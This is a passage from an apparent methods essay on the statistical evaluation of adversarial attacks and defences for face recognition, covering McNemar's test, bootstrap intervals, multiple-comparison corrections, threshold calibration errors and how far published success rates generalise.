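The exact number of transactions matters little near the optimum. FIDO's ten transactions would be optimal for these values of $B$ and $W$ if adding a person took 150 times as long as adding a transaction. A transaction should last no more than 30 seconds, so adding a person would take at most 75 minutes per instrument, which seems plausible.

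The formula minimises only the error in the success rate per trial. To also estimate the rate of success within several attempts, a digital study needs repeated trials even when the formula gives one trial per pair. Researchers can test every pair once and repeat the attack on a random subset, using as many attempts as the system would allow.

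## Can a few hundred pairs show that one attack or defence is better?

Comparing two attack success rates is harder than estimating one, because both have random error. If each rate has a standard error of $s$ and comes from its own sample, the difference between them has a standard error of about $1.41s$.

The probability that a test detects a difference that really exists is its power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, where the test reports a difference 5% of the time if there is none. To reach that power, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). With $n$ pairs per method and rates near 50%, the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect is

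$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

This is about 13 percentage points with 216 pairs, 9 with 500 and 6 with 1,000. Each figure is roughly twice the margin of error of a single rate.

### Running both methods on the same pairs

A study can detect smaller gaps by running both methods on the same pairs. Some pairs are easy for any attack and others are hard for all of them, and these pairs cancel out when the rates are subtracted. Only the pairs on which exactly one method succeeds affect the difference. If they make up a share $d$ of the sample, the formula becomes

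$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If two methods had success rates near 50% and unrelated outcomes, they would disagree on about half the pairs, and testing both on the same pairs would be no better than using separate sets of the same size. Similar methods disagree less often, so testing them on the same pairs makes a smaller gap detectable. The table gives the smallest detectable gap in percentage points.

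| Design | 156 pairs | 216 pairs | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 15.8 | 13.4 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Same pairs, methods disagree on 20% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Same pairs, methods disagree on 10% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Smaller gaps can still reach significance by luck, and the measured gap then tends to be larger than the true one. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated comparisons of two language models on 500 test items, where one model was truly 2 points better and the two disagreed on 10% of items. Only about 25% of the comparisons reached significance, and those exaggerated the true gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, nearly 80% reached significance and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

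### McNemar's test

The standard test for two methods on the same pairs is McNemar's test. In an invented example, attacks A and B both succeed on 220 of 500 pairs and both fail on another 220. A alone succeeds on 40 and B alone on 20, so the success rates are 52% and 48%. If the attacks were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B. The test measures how far the split is from even:

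$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} = 6.67$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 6.67 or more would occur about 1% of the time if the attacks were equally good. An unpaired test, which treats the two rates as coming from different samples, gives a statistic of 1.6 for the same data and does not detect the difference.

Some studies make the test slightly stricter by subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 6.02 here. *BACH* (2018), a competition in classifying breast cancer images, did this. Exact binomial probabilities are safer when there are few disagreements, and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses them when there are fewer than 25.

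McNemar's test needs the outcome of each pair under both methods, which papers rarely publish. The two published success rates do limit how many pairs can have different outcomes. In the example, A fails on 240 pairs and B on 260, so their outcomes could differ on anywhere from 20 to all 500 pairs. The difference between the attacks would be statistically significant if that number were 104 or fewer.

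### Resampling the difference

A bootstrap can also give a confidence interval for the gap between the two success rates, if each resample keeps both outcomes for a pair together and records the difference between the rates. In the invented example, the 95% interval is about 1 to 7 points in favour of A. Resampling the two attacks separately would break the link between their outcomes and widen the interval to roughly −2 to 10 points.

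Both McNemar's test and this bootstrap assume independent pairs. If the same people appear in several pairs, the bootstrap should resample people rather than pairs and keep both methods' outcomes for each person. With only five target people, it is safer to calculate the gap between the methods for each target and apply Student's t-distribution to the five gaps.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show that two methods are equal

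Readers often compare two methods by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that if two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it may also be significant when they do overlap.

If two rates come from separate samples and have the same standard error $s$, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the rates are $2 \times 1.96s = 3.92s$ apart. But a gap of only $1.96 \times 1.41s = 2.77s$ is significant at the 5% level, so the difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap by more than a quarter of their width. In simulations for *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to matching a test at the 5% level.

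Overlap between the intervals is even less informative when both methods are tested on the same pairs. In the McNemar example, the intervals are 47.6–56.4% and 43.6–52.4%. They overlap by more than half their width, yet the paired test shows a clear difference.

A non-significant test does not show that two methods are equal. To support that claim, the confidence interval for the difference has to exclude every gap large enough to matter. With 216 pairs and disagreement on 10% of them, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so an observed gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of about 4 points in either direction.

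### Many comparisons at once

Attack studies often report large tables of results, with a cell for each combination of model, dataset and limit on the change to the image. If a study tests for a difference in 40 cells at the 5% level and no real differences exist, it will still find two significant differences on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 87%.

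The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests and a 5% level, each p-value must be at or below 0.125%, which requires a McNemar statistic of about 10.4. The invented result of 6.67 would no longer be significant. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, tests the strongest at 5% divided by 40, the next at 5% divided by 39, and so on, and stops at the first failure. A team can also avoid most of this correction by naming one main comparison before it sees any results.

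### How strong is the evidence for StyleAT?

Shapira and colleagues publish both rates and intervals, which makes their work a good test case. Their defence, StyleAT, retrains a recognition model on altered faces so that it keeps matching them to the right person. They attacked seven ordinary models but built defended versions of only two, ResNet and RepVGG. The evidence for the defence therefore comes from two models, 216 LFW pairs and 156 VGG-Face pairs.

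The StyleAT paper tests each defended model against its own attack, BoundStyle, at four strengths and against DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack, at six. In the main test, the attacker has full access to the defended model. Two models and two datasets give 40 comparisons with an undefended model, and StyleAT has the higher robust accuracy in all 40, by 0.4 to 20.9 points. This consistency is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be, because the comparisons reuse the same face pairs and the same two defended models.

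The next table covers ResNet on LFW under BoundStyle. Shapira and colleagues list the intervals for the undefended model but only plot those for StyleAT, so the StyleAT intervals here use the Wald formula. The last column gives the lowest McNemar statistic the two rates allow, which occurs when the models disagree on as many pairs as possible.

| Attack strength | Undefended | StyleAT | Do the intervals overlap? | Lowest possible McNemar statistic |
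|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% (89.8–96.8) | 97.7% (95.7–99.7) | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 83.8% (78.7–88.4) | 91.7% (88.0–95.4) | Yes, by 0.4 points | 5.5 |
| 2 | 70.8% (64.8–76.8) | 84.3% (79.4–89.1) | No | 8.7 |
| 3 | 39.5% (32.9–46.2) | 50.7% (43.9–57.5) | Yes, by 2.3 points | 2.8 |

Shapira and colleagues report that StyleAT's intervals do not overlap the undefended model's at strengths 1.5 to 3. By these figures, ResNet's intervals overlap slightly at 1.5 and 3, but the conclusion that StyleAT helps still holds. At 1.5, McNemar's test would find a difference however the outcomes were distributed across the pairs. At 3, even an unpaired test finds one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

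At strength 1, they treat the overlap as a sign that the attack was too weak to separate the defences. The undefended model failed on 14 pairs and StyleAT on five. If the two models failed on no pairs in common, an exact test would give a p-value of 6.4%, just above the usual 5% threshold. A single shared failure would be enough to make the result significant. Some photographs are probably hard for both models, so the data may well show a gain that the overlap check missed.

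Elsewhere, the paper gives the rates at strength 3 as 39.52% and 50.72%. No whole number of successes out of 216 produces either figure, but they are consistent with 83 of 210 and 106 of 209. Although the appendix gives the sample size as 216, several images therefore seem to be missing from the counts, perhaps because the software found no face in them.

The evidence from VGG-Face is weaker, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that all the intervals there overlap. For ResNet under BoundStyle at strength 3, the rates are 34.6% and 35.3%, a difference of about one pair. Under DiffPrivate at strength 3, robust accuracy rises from 51.0% to 63.2%. In an unpaired test, this rise is significant when considered alone but not after a correction for 40 comparisons. Some gains on LFW remain significant after that correction. Under DiffPrivate at strength 4, the lowest possible McNemar statistics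 are 11.4 for ResNet and 24.7 for RepVGG, both above the required 10.4.

StyleAT can also be compared with DOA, an earlier defence designed for adversarial patches and glasses. On LFW, StyleAT clearly beats DOA under BoundStyle at the two highest strengths. Under DiffPrivate, StyleAT has higher robust accuracy in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two datasets, but the intervals overlap in all 24. DOA leads in three, by 0.4 to 0.7 points, a difference of one pair each time. The improvement on unaltered LFW images, from 99.1% to 99.5%, also amounts to one pair.

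The largest gains come from a different test, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence and prepares the images against the undefended model. The paper's introduction reports maximum gains of 28.6 points against BoundStyle and 46.3 against DiffPrivate, while its results section reports 33.3 and 50.9. Both sets of figures are the highest of many results, so chance has probably inflated them somewhat.

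For RepVGG on LFW under the strongest DiffPrivate attack, robust accuracy rises from 38.0% to 88.9% with the defence. Random error cannot explain a gap of 50.9 points, but the comparison favours the defended model because the attacker designed the images to fool the undefended one, and DiffPrivate images often fail on any other model. When the attacker prepares images against the defended model itself, the gain in the same setting is 12.0 points, which is a better measure of protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

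### Was resampling by pair right for StyleAT?

Shapira and colleagues resample by pair, which is appropriate for a single rate if every pair shows a different person. They don't report whether anyone appears in more than one pair. If some people do, the intervals are probably too narrow.

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare these defences, because every defence was tested on the same pairs. Resampling the difference in attack success rate between two defences would probably have given narrower intervals and shown which defence was better in several of the cells where the separate intervals overlap. This would use the existing outcomes and require no further attacks.

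Both kinds of resampling treat the finished model as fixed, so the intervals don't include the randomness of training. They support the claim that these two defended models are more robust than the originals. Showing that the StyleAT method reliably produces such models would require several training runs with the final settings. Each training run took about four days on eight graphics cards.

### Rankings built from other papers' figures

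A comparison is even weaker if the rates come from different papers. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, from March 2026, lists a 26.7% success rate on FaceNet for its own attack, next to 4.7% for Adv-Hat and 9.1% for Adv-Glasses, two older attacks that place a pattern on a hat or on glasses.

The two older rates match figures that *Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reported for FaceNet on CelebA-HQ. If that paper is the source, the conditions compare as follows.

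| Condition | 4.7% and 9.1% | 26.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Image collection | CelebA-HQ | CelebA-HQ |
| Attacked model | FaceNet | FaceNet |
| Pairs | 1,000, from 100 source and 10 target faces | Number not stated |
| Threshold | 0.409, for a false-accept rate of 1% | Value not stated |
| Attacker's access | Images prepared on two other models | Unclear whether the attack was trained on FaceNet itself |
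| Altered area | Hat or glasses | Patch at a random position |

The two studies share only the collection and the model's name. A lower threshold, direct access to FaceNet, or differences in image preparation could each account for much of the gap. Random error is a smaller concern. If all three rates came from 1,000 independent pairs, the 17.6-point gap between the new attack and Adv-Glasses would be more than ten standard errors.

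Attack success rates can vary greatly with test conditions. The 2026 paper's introduction cites a success rate of up to 75% for impersonation in the original study of adversarial glasses, about eight times the 9.1% in the paper's own ranking.

The choice of competitors also affects the ranking. The same results column in Jia and colleagues' paper includes 15.8% for Gen-AP (another patch attack), 21.6% for Adv-Face and 31.8% for their own method. Adding these would move the new attack from first place to second. According to the 2026 paper, its method does not outperform the best existing ones, but has the advantage of needing only one training process for all targets.

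Jia and colleagues' own ranking is more reliable because they tested 11 methods on the same pairs, models and thresholds. However, they did not hold every method to the same limit on changes to the image. Small differences in the ranking still need a paired test. Removing one component of their method lowered the FaceNet rate on CelebA-HQ from 31.8% to 30.2%, a difference of 16 pairs out of 1,000. Even if the pairs were independent, that difference would be significant only if the two versions had different outcomes on 66 pairs or fewer.

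Researchers can compare a new attack fairly with older ones by rerunning the older attacks on their own pairs, with the same attacked model, threshold and access. If the older study had published its list of pairs, its threshold and the outcome for each pair, they could instead run the new attack on that list and apply McNemar's test without rerunning the older attacks.

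## How much do the threshold and image preparation matter?

Setting the threshold too low, or preparing images differently from a deployed system, can cause systematic errors several times larger than the margins calculated so far. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured both errors in research that uses attacks to protect people's privacy.

### Where the threshold comes from

To set a threshold for a nominal false-accept rate (FAR) such as 1%, researchers compare unaltered photographs of different people and find the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceed. This threshold depends on how they prepare the photographs. Whole photographs often share backgrounds and framing, so a model gives pairs of different people higher similarities than it would on aligned crops, and the threshold must be higher to keep the same FAR.

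Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed 13 methods from 2021 to 2026, mostly by reading their released code. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, detects and aligns the face before scoring. Four methods crop the image to the box drawn by a face detector, seven use the whole image, and one has no documented preparation. Three of the 13 have no released evaluation script, so the evidence on them is weaker.

Ten of the 13 still use the same four thresholds, one for each of the usual models. The earliest copy is in the July 2021 code for a method called Adv-Makeup, which scored photographs that were already aligned. Seven later code releases repeat the numbers to six decimal places, and no paper explains where they came from. The FaceNet value, 0.409, matches the threshold that Jia and colleagues used.

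To check these thresholds, Parlayıcı and colleagues compared 500 unaltered photographs from FFHQ, a public collection of portraits, with one another.

| Model | Copied threshold | Correct threshold, aligned crops | Correct threshold, whole images | Actual FAR, aligned crops | Actual FAR, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
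| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The copied thresholds are roughly right for aligned crops, but on whole images they give a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 2.3% to 5.4% instead of the nominal 1%. FFHQ does not label who is in each photograph, so the researchers repeated the test on 500 labelled people from CelebA-HQ. The FAR was 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops. The confidence intervals for whole images and aligned crops overlapped only for FaceNet.

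A newly calculated threshold is also wrong if the study prepares its images differently from those used to set it. On three newer models, thresholds set to give a FAR of 1% on aligned crops gave FARs of 1.3% to 2.7% on whole images and 2.6% to 8.9% on bounding-box crops. Small changes to the alignment, such as a different output size or a slightly wider crop, kept the FAR between 0.97% and 1.11%. Dai and colleagues caution that their thresholds do not apply to a different detector or crop size. They use much lower FARs, where a few very similar pairs determine the threshold, so small differences in preparation may matter more.

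### How a low threshold affects impersonation and dodging

Suppose a study scores whole images on MobileFace with the copied threshold of 0.302 instead of the correct 0.402, and an altered image has a similarity of 0.35 to its reference image. The study would count the two images as a match, which is a success for an impersonation attack and a failure for a dodging attack. The correct threshold would reverse both results. A threshold that is too low therefore raises impersonation rates and lowers dodging rates.

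Parlayıcı and colleagues ran AMT-GAN and DiffAM, two published impersonation methods that alter a face's makeup, and scored the results on whole images. Correcting the thresholds reduced the average success rate over the four models from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. Sampling error cannot explain these drops, because both rates for each method come from the same altered images. Each drop is also more than five times the 3-point margin of error that 1,000 independent face pairs would give.

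These figures are not corrections of the published ones. The DiffAM paper reports an average of 75.79%, but the researchers obtained 31.6% with its released code. Their scoring closely matched that of DiffAM's code on the same images, so the difference probably arose when the images were made. Averaging over the five makeup styles used in the original tests would close only about 15% of the gap.

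Published tables can also disagree when the stated thresholds are the same. The papers on DiffAM and another method, Adv-CPG, both test AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ and state the same four thresholds. One reports success rates of 35.1%, 77.0%, 16.6% and 50.7% on IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace, while the other reports 12.1%, 53.3%, 4.9% and 48.0%. The largest gap is 23.7 points. If each rate came from its own sample of 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be at most 4.4 points. Neither paper documents a choice that would explain the gap.

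### Scoring the same files after alignment

Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered files twice, as whole images and as aligned crops, to isolate the effect of image preparation. They set a separate threshold for each at a nominal FAR of 1%. The table gives the dodging rates on FFHQ, averaged over the four models.

| Attack | Photographs | Whole images | Aligned crops | Change in points (95% interval) |
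|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, a standard attack | 1,000 | 54.8% | 24.4% | −30.5 (−32.2 to −28.8) |
| The researchers' own attack | 1,000 | 92.9% | 86.0% | −6.9 (−8.0 to −5.8) |
| TIP-IM | 300 | 17.8% | 42.9% | +25.2 (+22.6 to +27.8) |

Aligning the face instead of shrinking the whole photograph reduced MI-FGSM's measured protection by 56% and that of the researchers' own attack by 7%. Most of the loss comes from resizing, and little comes from cropping. Alignment leaves the face about 28% larger than shrinking the whole photograph does, so the model samples the altered image at different points, which weakens a pattern made for the original points. Moving the sampling points by half an output pixel, without changing the scale or crop, reduced MI-FGSM's rate on IR152 by 55.5 percentage points. The researchers' own attack lost at most 3.5 points on any model.

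TIP-IM gained from alignment because it was the only one of the three that prepared its changes on aligned faces. In a matched comparison of four attacks, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points when scored on whole images but fell within the range of the other three when scored on aligned crops. Image preparation can therefore change the ranking of attacks as well as their individual success rates. The researchers did not reproduce TIP-IM's published configuration exactly, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the rates themselves.

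The 56% loss for MI-FGSM also depends on how images were prepared for the surrogate models. It fell to 36% in a run of 300 photographs, each prepared as the developers of each surrogate had specified. The paper does not correct for its many tests, although the main changes lie far outside their confidence intervals. Once the thresholds were correct, the paper found no separable loss from alignment for impersonation. AMT-GAN's rate changed by −1.3 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +1.5, and DiffAM's rose by 8.1 points, mostly because of MobileFace.

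A test on the commercial service Face++ supports using aligned crops. For 99 photographs altered by MI-FGSM, the dodging rate was 13.1% on Face++. On IR152, it was 13% for aligned crops and 72% for whole images. The close match between Face++ and the aligned crops is partly luck, since the interval for Face++ runs from 7% to 20% and its model is not IR152. Across four sets of altered images, the rates on aligned crops differed from those on Face++ by 7.2 points on average, and the rates on whole images differed by 31.7 points.

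### Why differences shrink near 0% and 100%

A success rate changes only when a similarity crosses the threshold. If an attack succeeds on 3% of whole images, alignment can reduce the rate by at most 3 percentage points, however strongly it affects the similarities. If the attack succeeds on nearly every image, most similarities may be so far below the threshold that they would stay below it after a moderate increase.

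Parlayıcı and colleagues showed this by running MI-FGSM on 300 photographs with different limits on how much each pixel could change. The last column gives the average change in similarity, which is explained below.

| Largest change per pixel | Dodging rate, whole images | Change after alignment | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | −11.0 points | −0.037 |
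| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | −20.1 points | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 points | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 points | −0.028 |

The largest change in the success rate is 8.2 times the smallest, while the largest change in similarity is only 1.34 times the smallest. Dividing the loss by the original rate does not remove this variation, because the relative loss still falls from 82% at the weakest setting to 5% at the strongest. The losses of 56% and 7% in the main test therefore apply only at the attack strengths tested.

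### The paired cosine shift

For each altered photograph, the paired cosine shift compares its similarity to the original under the two kinds of preparation. Let $\tau$ be the threshold for each kind. A dodging attack succeeds if $\tau - \cos$ is positive. Switching from whole images to aligned crops changes this quantity by

$$(\tau_{\text{aligned}} - \tau_{\text{whole}}) - (\cos_{\text{aligned}} - \cos_{\text{whole}})$$

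An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself under both kinds of preparation, so for that photograph only the difference between the thresholds remains. Subtracting this difference leaves the part due to the attack:

$$\Delta\cos = \cos_{\text{whole}} - \cos_{\text{aligned}}$$

A negative value means the altered photograph stays more similar to the original after alignment, so scoring whole images overstated the protection. This result doesn't use a threshold, so the evidence that image preparation matters holds even if a reader rejects the researchers' thresholds.

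In the main test, the average shift was −0.109 for MI-FGSM, about one standard deviation of the similarities between different people. It was only −0.013 for the researchers' own attack, but −0.063 without MobileFace, which shifted in the opposite direction. MobileFace shifted in the opposite direction from the other three models in five of six combinations of attack and dataset, and the paper explains only part of this.

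The paired cosine shift does not measure how many people an attack protects. In the table, the same shift of −0.037 corresponds to a loss of 11.0 points at one attack strength and 22.2 at another. Converting a shift into an error rate requires a threshold and a population of pairs, so a study needs to report success rates as well.

### Stricter thresholds

Lowering the permitted FAR raises the threshold, which makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. On whole images from CelebA-HQ, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's dodging rate rose from 43.5% at a FAR of 10% to 74.7% at 1%. A privacy tool can therefore look more effective just because its developers tested it at a stricter threshold.

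Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, tested impersonation against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. Amazon sets the default threshold at 80 and recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. The researchers ran their own attack and an earlier one on LFW, using the scores the service returned for 100 images per target person.

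| Confidence threshold | Earlier attack, original report | Earlier attack, repeated in 2026 | Strongest new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 27.0% | 21.13% | 99.90% |
| 90 | 13.9% | 9.27% | 99.83% |
| 99 | Not reported | 0.33% | 92.80% |

The strictest threshold stopped the earlier attack almost completely but not the new one. The new attack succeeded nearly every time at thresholds of 80 and 90, so those results don't show how much it weakens at 99. A success rate measured at one threshold therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate at another.

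At a threshold of 80, the repeated attack also did 5.9 points worse than originally reported. Kim and colleagues suspect that a change in the service caused the drop, since they tested version 7 of its face model and the original team had probably used version 6. Differences between the rebuilt attack and the original could also have contributed. A success rate measured on a commercial service is hard to interpret later unless the study records the test date and model version.

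*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) reports how often recognition models still retrieved the original identity after altered images passed through software that replaces each face with a synthetic one. This rate differs from an ordinary attack success rate, and a lower value means better privacy. The table averages the results over six recognition models and several types of attack.

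| Nominal FAR | Images altered using CosFace | Images altered using ArcFace | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.49% | 20.09% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.90% | 14.71% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.44% | 7.26% | 0.00% |

The de-identification software uses ArcFace, so the ArcFace column represents an attacker with access to that model. This attacker succeeded 2.4 times as often as one using CosFace at the loosest threshold and five times as often at the strictest. Claims about how much better one attack is than another therefore also need a stated threshold.

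Rosberg and colleagues set their thresholds on pairs from VGGFace2, a collection of photographs, and applied them to FaceForensics++, a collection of videos. The actual FARs on the videos may differ from the nominal ones, as they did for the copied thresholds.

### A threshold is itself an estimate

Parlayıcı and colleagues set thresholds using 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. Each photograph appears in 499 of those pairs, so the sample size is still 500, as the researchers point out.

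In the CelebA-HQ test, the copied threshold gave MobileFace a FAR of 8.87% on whole images, with a 95% interval of 7.37% to 10.21% from resampling people. Treating all 124,750 pairs as independent would give a margin of error of less than 0.2 points. The actual interval is about nine times as wide, so the estimate is only as precise as one from roughly 1,500 independent pairs.

*Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) applies the variance formula for comparing everyone with everyone to this problem. The error depends on how unevenly false acceptances are spread across people. This is measured by $\kappa$, the variance of people's individual false-accept rates divided by the square of the average rate. With one image of each of 500 people, a FAR of 1% and an illustrative $\kappa$ of 1, the standard error of the measured FAR is 9.4% of the FAR, compared with 2.8% if the pairs were independent.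 A threshold meant to give 1% would then usually give between 0.8% and 1.2%. This uncertainty is small compared with the error from using the copied thresholds on whole images.

Khazem tested the consequences on images of objects, products and landmarks, not faces. Thresholds taken directly from all the pairs gave false-accept rates up to 2.87 times the intended level. A stricter method added a safety margin that should have kept the rate within its limit in 95% of calibrations, but it treated the pairs as independent. In the worst setting, the rate exceeded the limit in 55% of calibrations.

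Testing at a strict threshold requires many more people. Dai and colleagues estimated that, at a false acceptance rate of one in a million, the 15.6 million different-person comparisons in the IJB-C benchmark are equivalent to only 2.7 million independent ones. That gives fewer than three independent false acceptances, while even a lenient rule requires ten.

For their tests on open models, Kim and colleagues estimated a one-in-a-million threshold by drawing 4,096 people at random from CASIA-WebFace, another public collection. Each draw produced 8.4 million pairs, so only about eight lay above the threshold. Averaging over 1,000 draws reduces the effect of chance, but not error from the choice of collection. The researchers think their thresholds are probably strict enough, because at FARs of 1% and 0.1% CASIA-WebFace often gave thresholds similar to or higher than those from the test collections.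 But those FARs are at least a thousand times higher than the one they needed.

Too few calibration pairs can also leave a threshold undetermined. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared 300 unaltered pairs of different people on Amazon Rekognition, and none scored above 10. Any threshold from 10 to 90 was therefore compatible with a FAR of 1%. Over that range, the dodging rate of their own attack rose from 7% to 32%, so they reported results for the whole range.

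### Recomputing the threshold in each resample

A confidence interval for an attack success rate usually treats the threshold as exact. Dai and colleagues avoided this when they estimated error rates on unaltered images. They resampled people 2,000 times and recalculated both the threshold and the error rate each time. An attack study can do the same with its stored similarities:

1. Draw people from the calibration set at random, with replacement.
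2. Compare the unaltered images of different people in the draw, and find the threshold that gives the intended FAR.
3. Resample the attacked pairs, by person if people recur.
4. Score the resampled pairs against the new threshold and record the success rate.
5. Repeat these steps a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

If the same people appear in the calibration set and the attacked pairs, a single draw of people should determine both samples. The procedure requires no further attacks.

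Step 2 has to exclude comparisons of a person with themselves. When Parlayıcı and colleagues resampled 500 people with one photograph each, a typical draw contained about 250 pairs of identical photographs, each with a similarity of 1. At a FAR of 1%, only about 1,247 pairs should lie above the threshold, so including those 250 would make the threshold noticeably too high.

Threshold uncertainty matters most when many altered images score close to the threshold. For MobileFace on whole images from CelebA-HQ, the 95% interval for the correct threshold ran from 0.423 to 0.450. Suppose, for illustration, that each 0.01 of similarity in that range contains 3% of attacked pairs. Threshold uncertainty alone then gives the success rate a margin of about ±4 percentage points. With 1,000 independent attacked pairs and a success rate near 50%, the combined margin is ±5.1 points instead of ±3.1. Using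 10,000 pairs reduces it only to ±4.2 points, because more attacked pairs don't reduce the threshold uncertainty, which comes from the 500 calibration photographs.

A study of one product at its published threshold can treat that threshold as fixed. Researchers need to recalculate the threshold when they make a claim about a specific false-accept rate, such as "the attack succeeds on 40% of pairs at a false-accept rate of 1%".

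## How far do the results generalise?

A margin of error applies only to what the study sampled, even if it accounts for people who appear in more than one pair and for the uncertainty in an estimated threshold. Readers usually want to apply the success rate more widely, for example to next year's software or to a camera at a door. They can extend a result in at least six ways, and each needs its own evidence.

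Several examples come from Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA), an impersonation attack that Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced. It prepares images on many retrained versions of one surrogate model. They do not state the number of pairs, but they say that they used the same LFW and CelebA-HQ data as earlier papers, including Zhou's 2022 study of 1,000 pairs, so the number is probably 1,000 per dataset.

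| Direction | What a study has to sample | Example of a measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Other pairs from the same dataset | Pairs, at random | Usually within the margin of error |
| Other people | People | DIM on MobileFace: 44.3% with one target person, 31.9% with five |
| Other attacked models | Models | DPA: 98.2% on IRSE50, 67.7% on IR152 |
| Other cameras and datasets | Sources of images | DPA on a defended IR152: 55.4% on LFW, 37.1% on CelebA-HQ |
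| Later software versions | One product at several dates | An attack on Amazon Rekognition: 27.0% at first, 21.13% when repeated |
| Stronger attacks | Attacks, including ones designed for the system | On FaceNet: 7.5% with FIM, an older attack, and 90.8% with DPA |

A confidence interval over pairs covers only the first row, and only if the study drew its pairs at random.

### Fixed and random factors

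Statisticians call a factor fixed if a study includes every case its claim is about, and random if the cases are a sample from a larger set that the claim is about. A company that tests the one recognition model it uses can treat the model as fixed. A paper that claims its attack threatens "face recognition systems" has to treat the models it tested as a sample, even if there was only one.

Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, showed that a result can generalise to new readers without generalising to new words. Suppose an experiment finds that people read 20 nouns significantly faster than 20 verbs. If the analysis treats the readers as a sample but the words as fixed, the result implies that other readers would probably show the same difference with the same 40 words. It does not show that people read nouns in general faster than verbs, because the 20 nouns may happen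 to be easy ones. Clark called for tests that treat both readers and words as samples.

In *The Generalizability Crisis*, Tal Yarkoni (2022) extended the argument to everything else an experiment holds constant, such as the task, the place and the experimenter. One of his examples is a large replication of a finding that people recognise a face less well after describing it in words. More than 2,000 people took part, but they all watched the same video. The narrow interval around the estimated effect therefore applies only to that video, and the data don't show how much the effect would vary with others. An attack study with a thousand source images and one target person has the same weakness.

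If people, models and pairs all count as samples, the variance of an average success rate over $g$ people, $m$ models and $n$ pairs is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{ASR}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pairs}}}{n}$$

Treating a factor as fixed removes its term from the formula, which narrows the interval but limits the claim to the values of that factor that were tested. Adding pairs shrinks only the last term. The formula is a simplification because it leaves out cases such as a person who is easy to imitate on one model and hard on another.

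### Models as a sample

Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested DPA on four ordinary models and on versions of those models that their developers had trained to resist altered images. The next table gives the success rates, some of which come from the paper's supplement. A dash marks the surrogate.

| Attacked model | Surrogate MobileFace, LFW | Surrogate FaceNet, LFW | Surrogate MobileFace, CelebA-HQ |
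|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 67.7% | 42.6% | 59.6% |
| IRSE50 | 98.2% | 65.0% | 97.2% |
| FaceNet | 90.8% | – | 83.5% |
| MobileFace | – | 56.9% | – |
| IR152, defended | 55.4% | 47.3% | 37.1% |
| IRSE50, defended | 66.4% | 45.4% | 57.5% |
| FaceNet, defended | 42.6% | 54.0% | 27.4% |
| MobileFace, defended | 71.6% | 31.1% | 61.7% |

The seven rates in the first column have a mean of 70.4% and a standard deviation of 19.2 points. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 7 gives a standard error of 7.3 points. With seven values, the multiplier from Student's t-distribution is 2.45, so the 95% interval for the mean runs from 52.6% to 88.1%. The margin is nearly 18 points, compared with about 3 points for a single model tested on 1,000 independent pairs.

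The interval is for the average rate over a population of similar models. The rate on one new model is much less certain. Its range is the mean plus or minus 2.45 × 19.2 × √(1 + 1/7), or 50 points, so it runs from 20% to the maximum of 100%. The published average is therefore almost no help in predicting the rate on a different recognition model.

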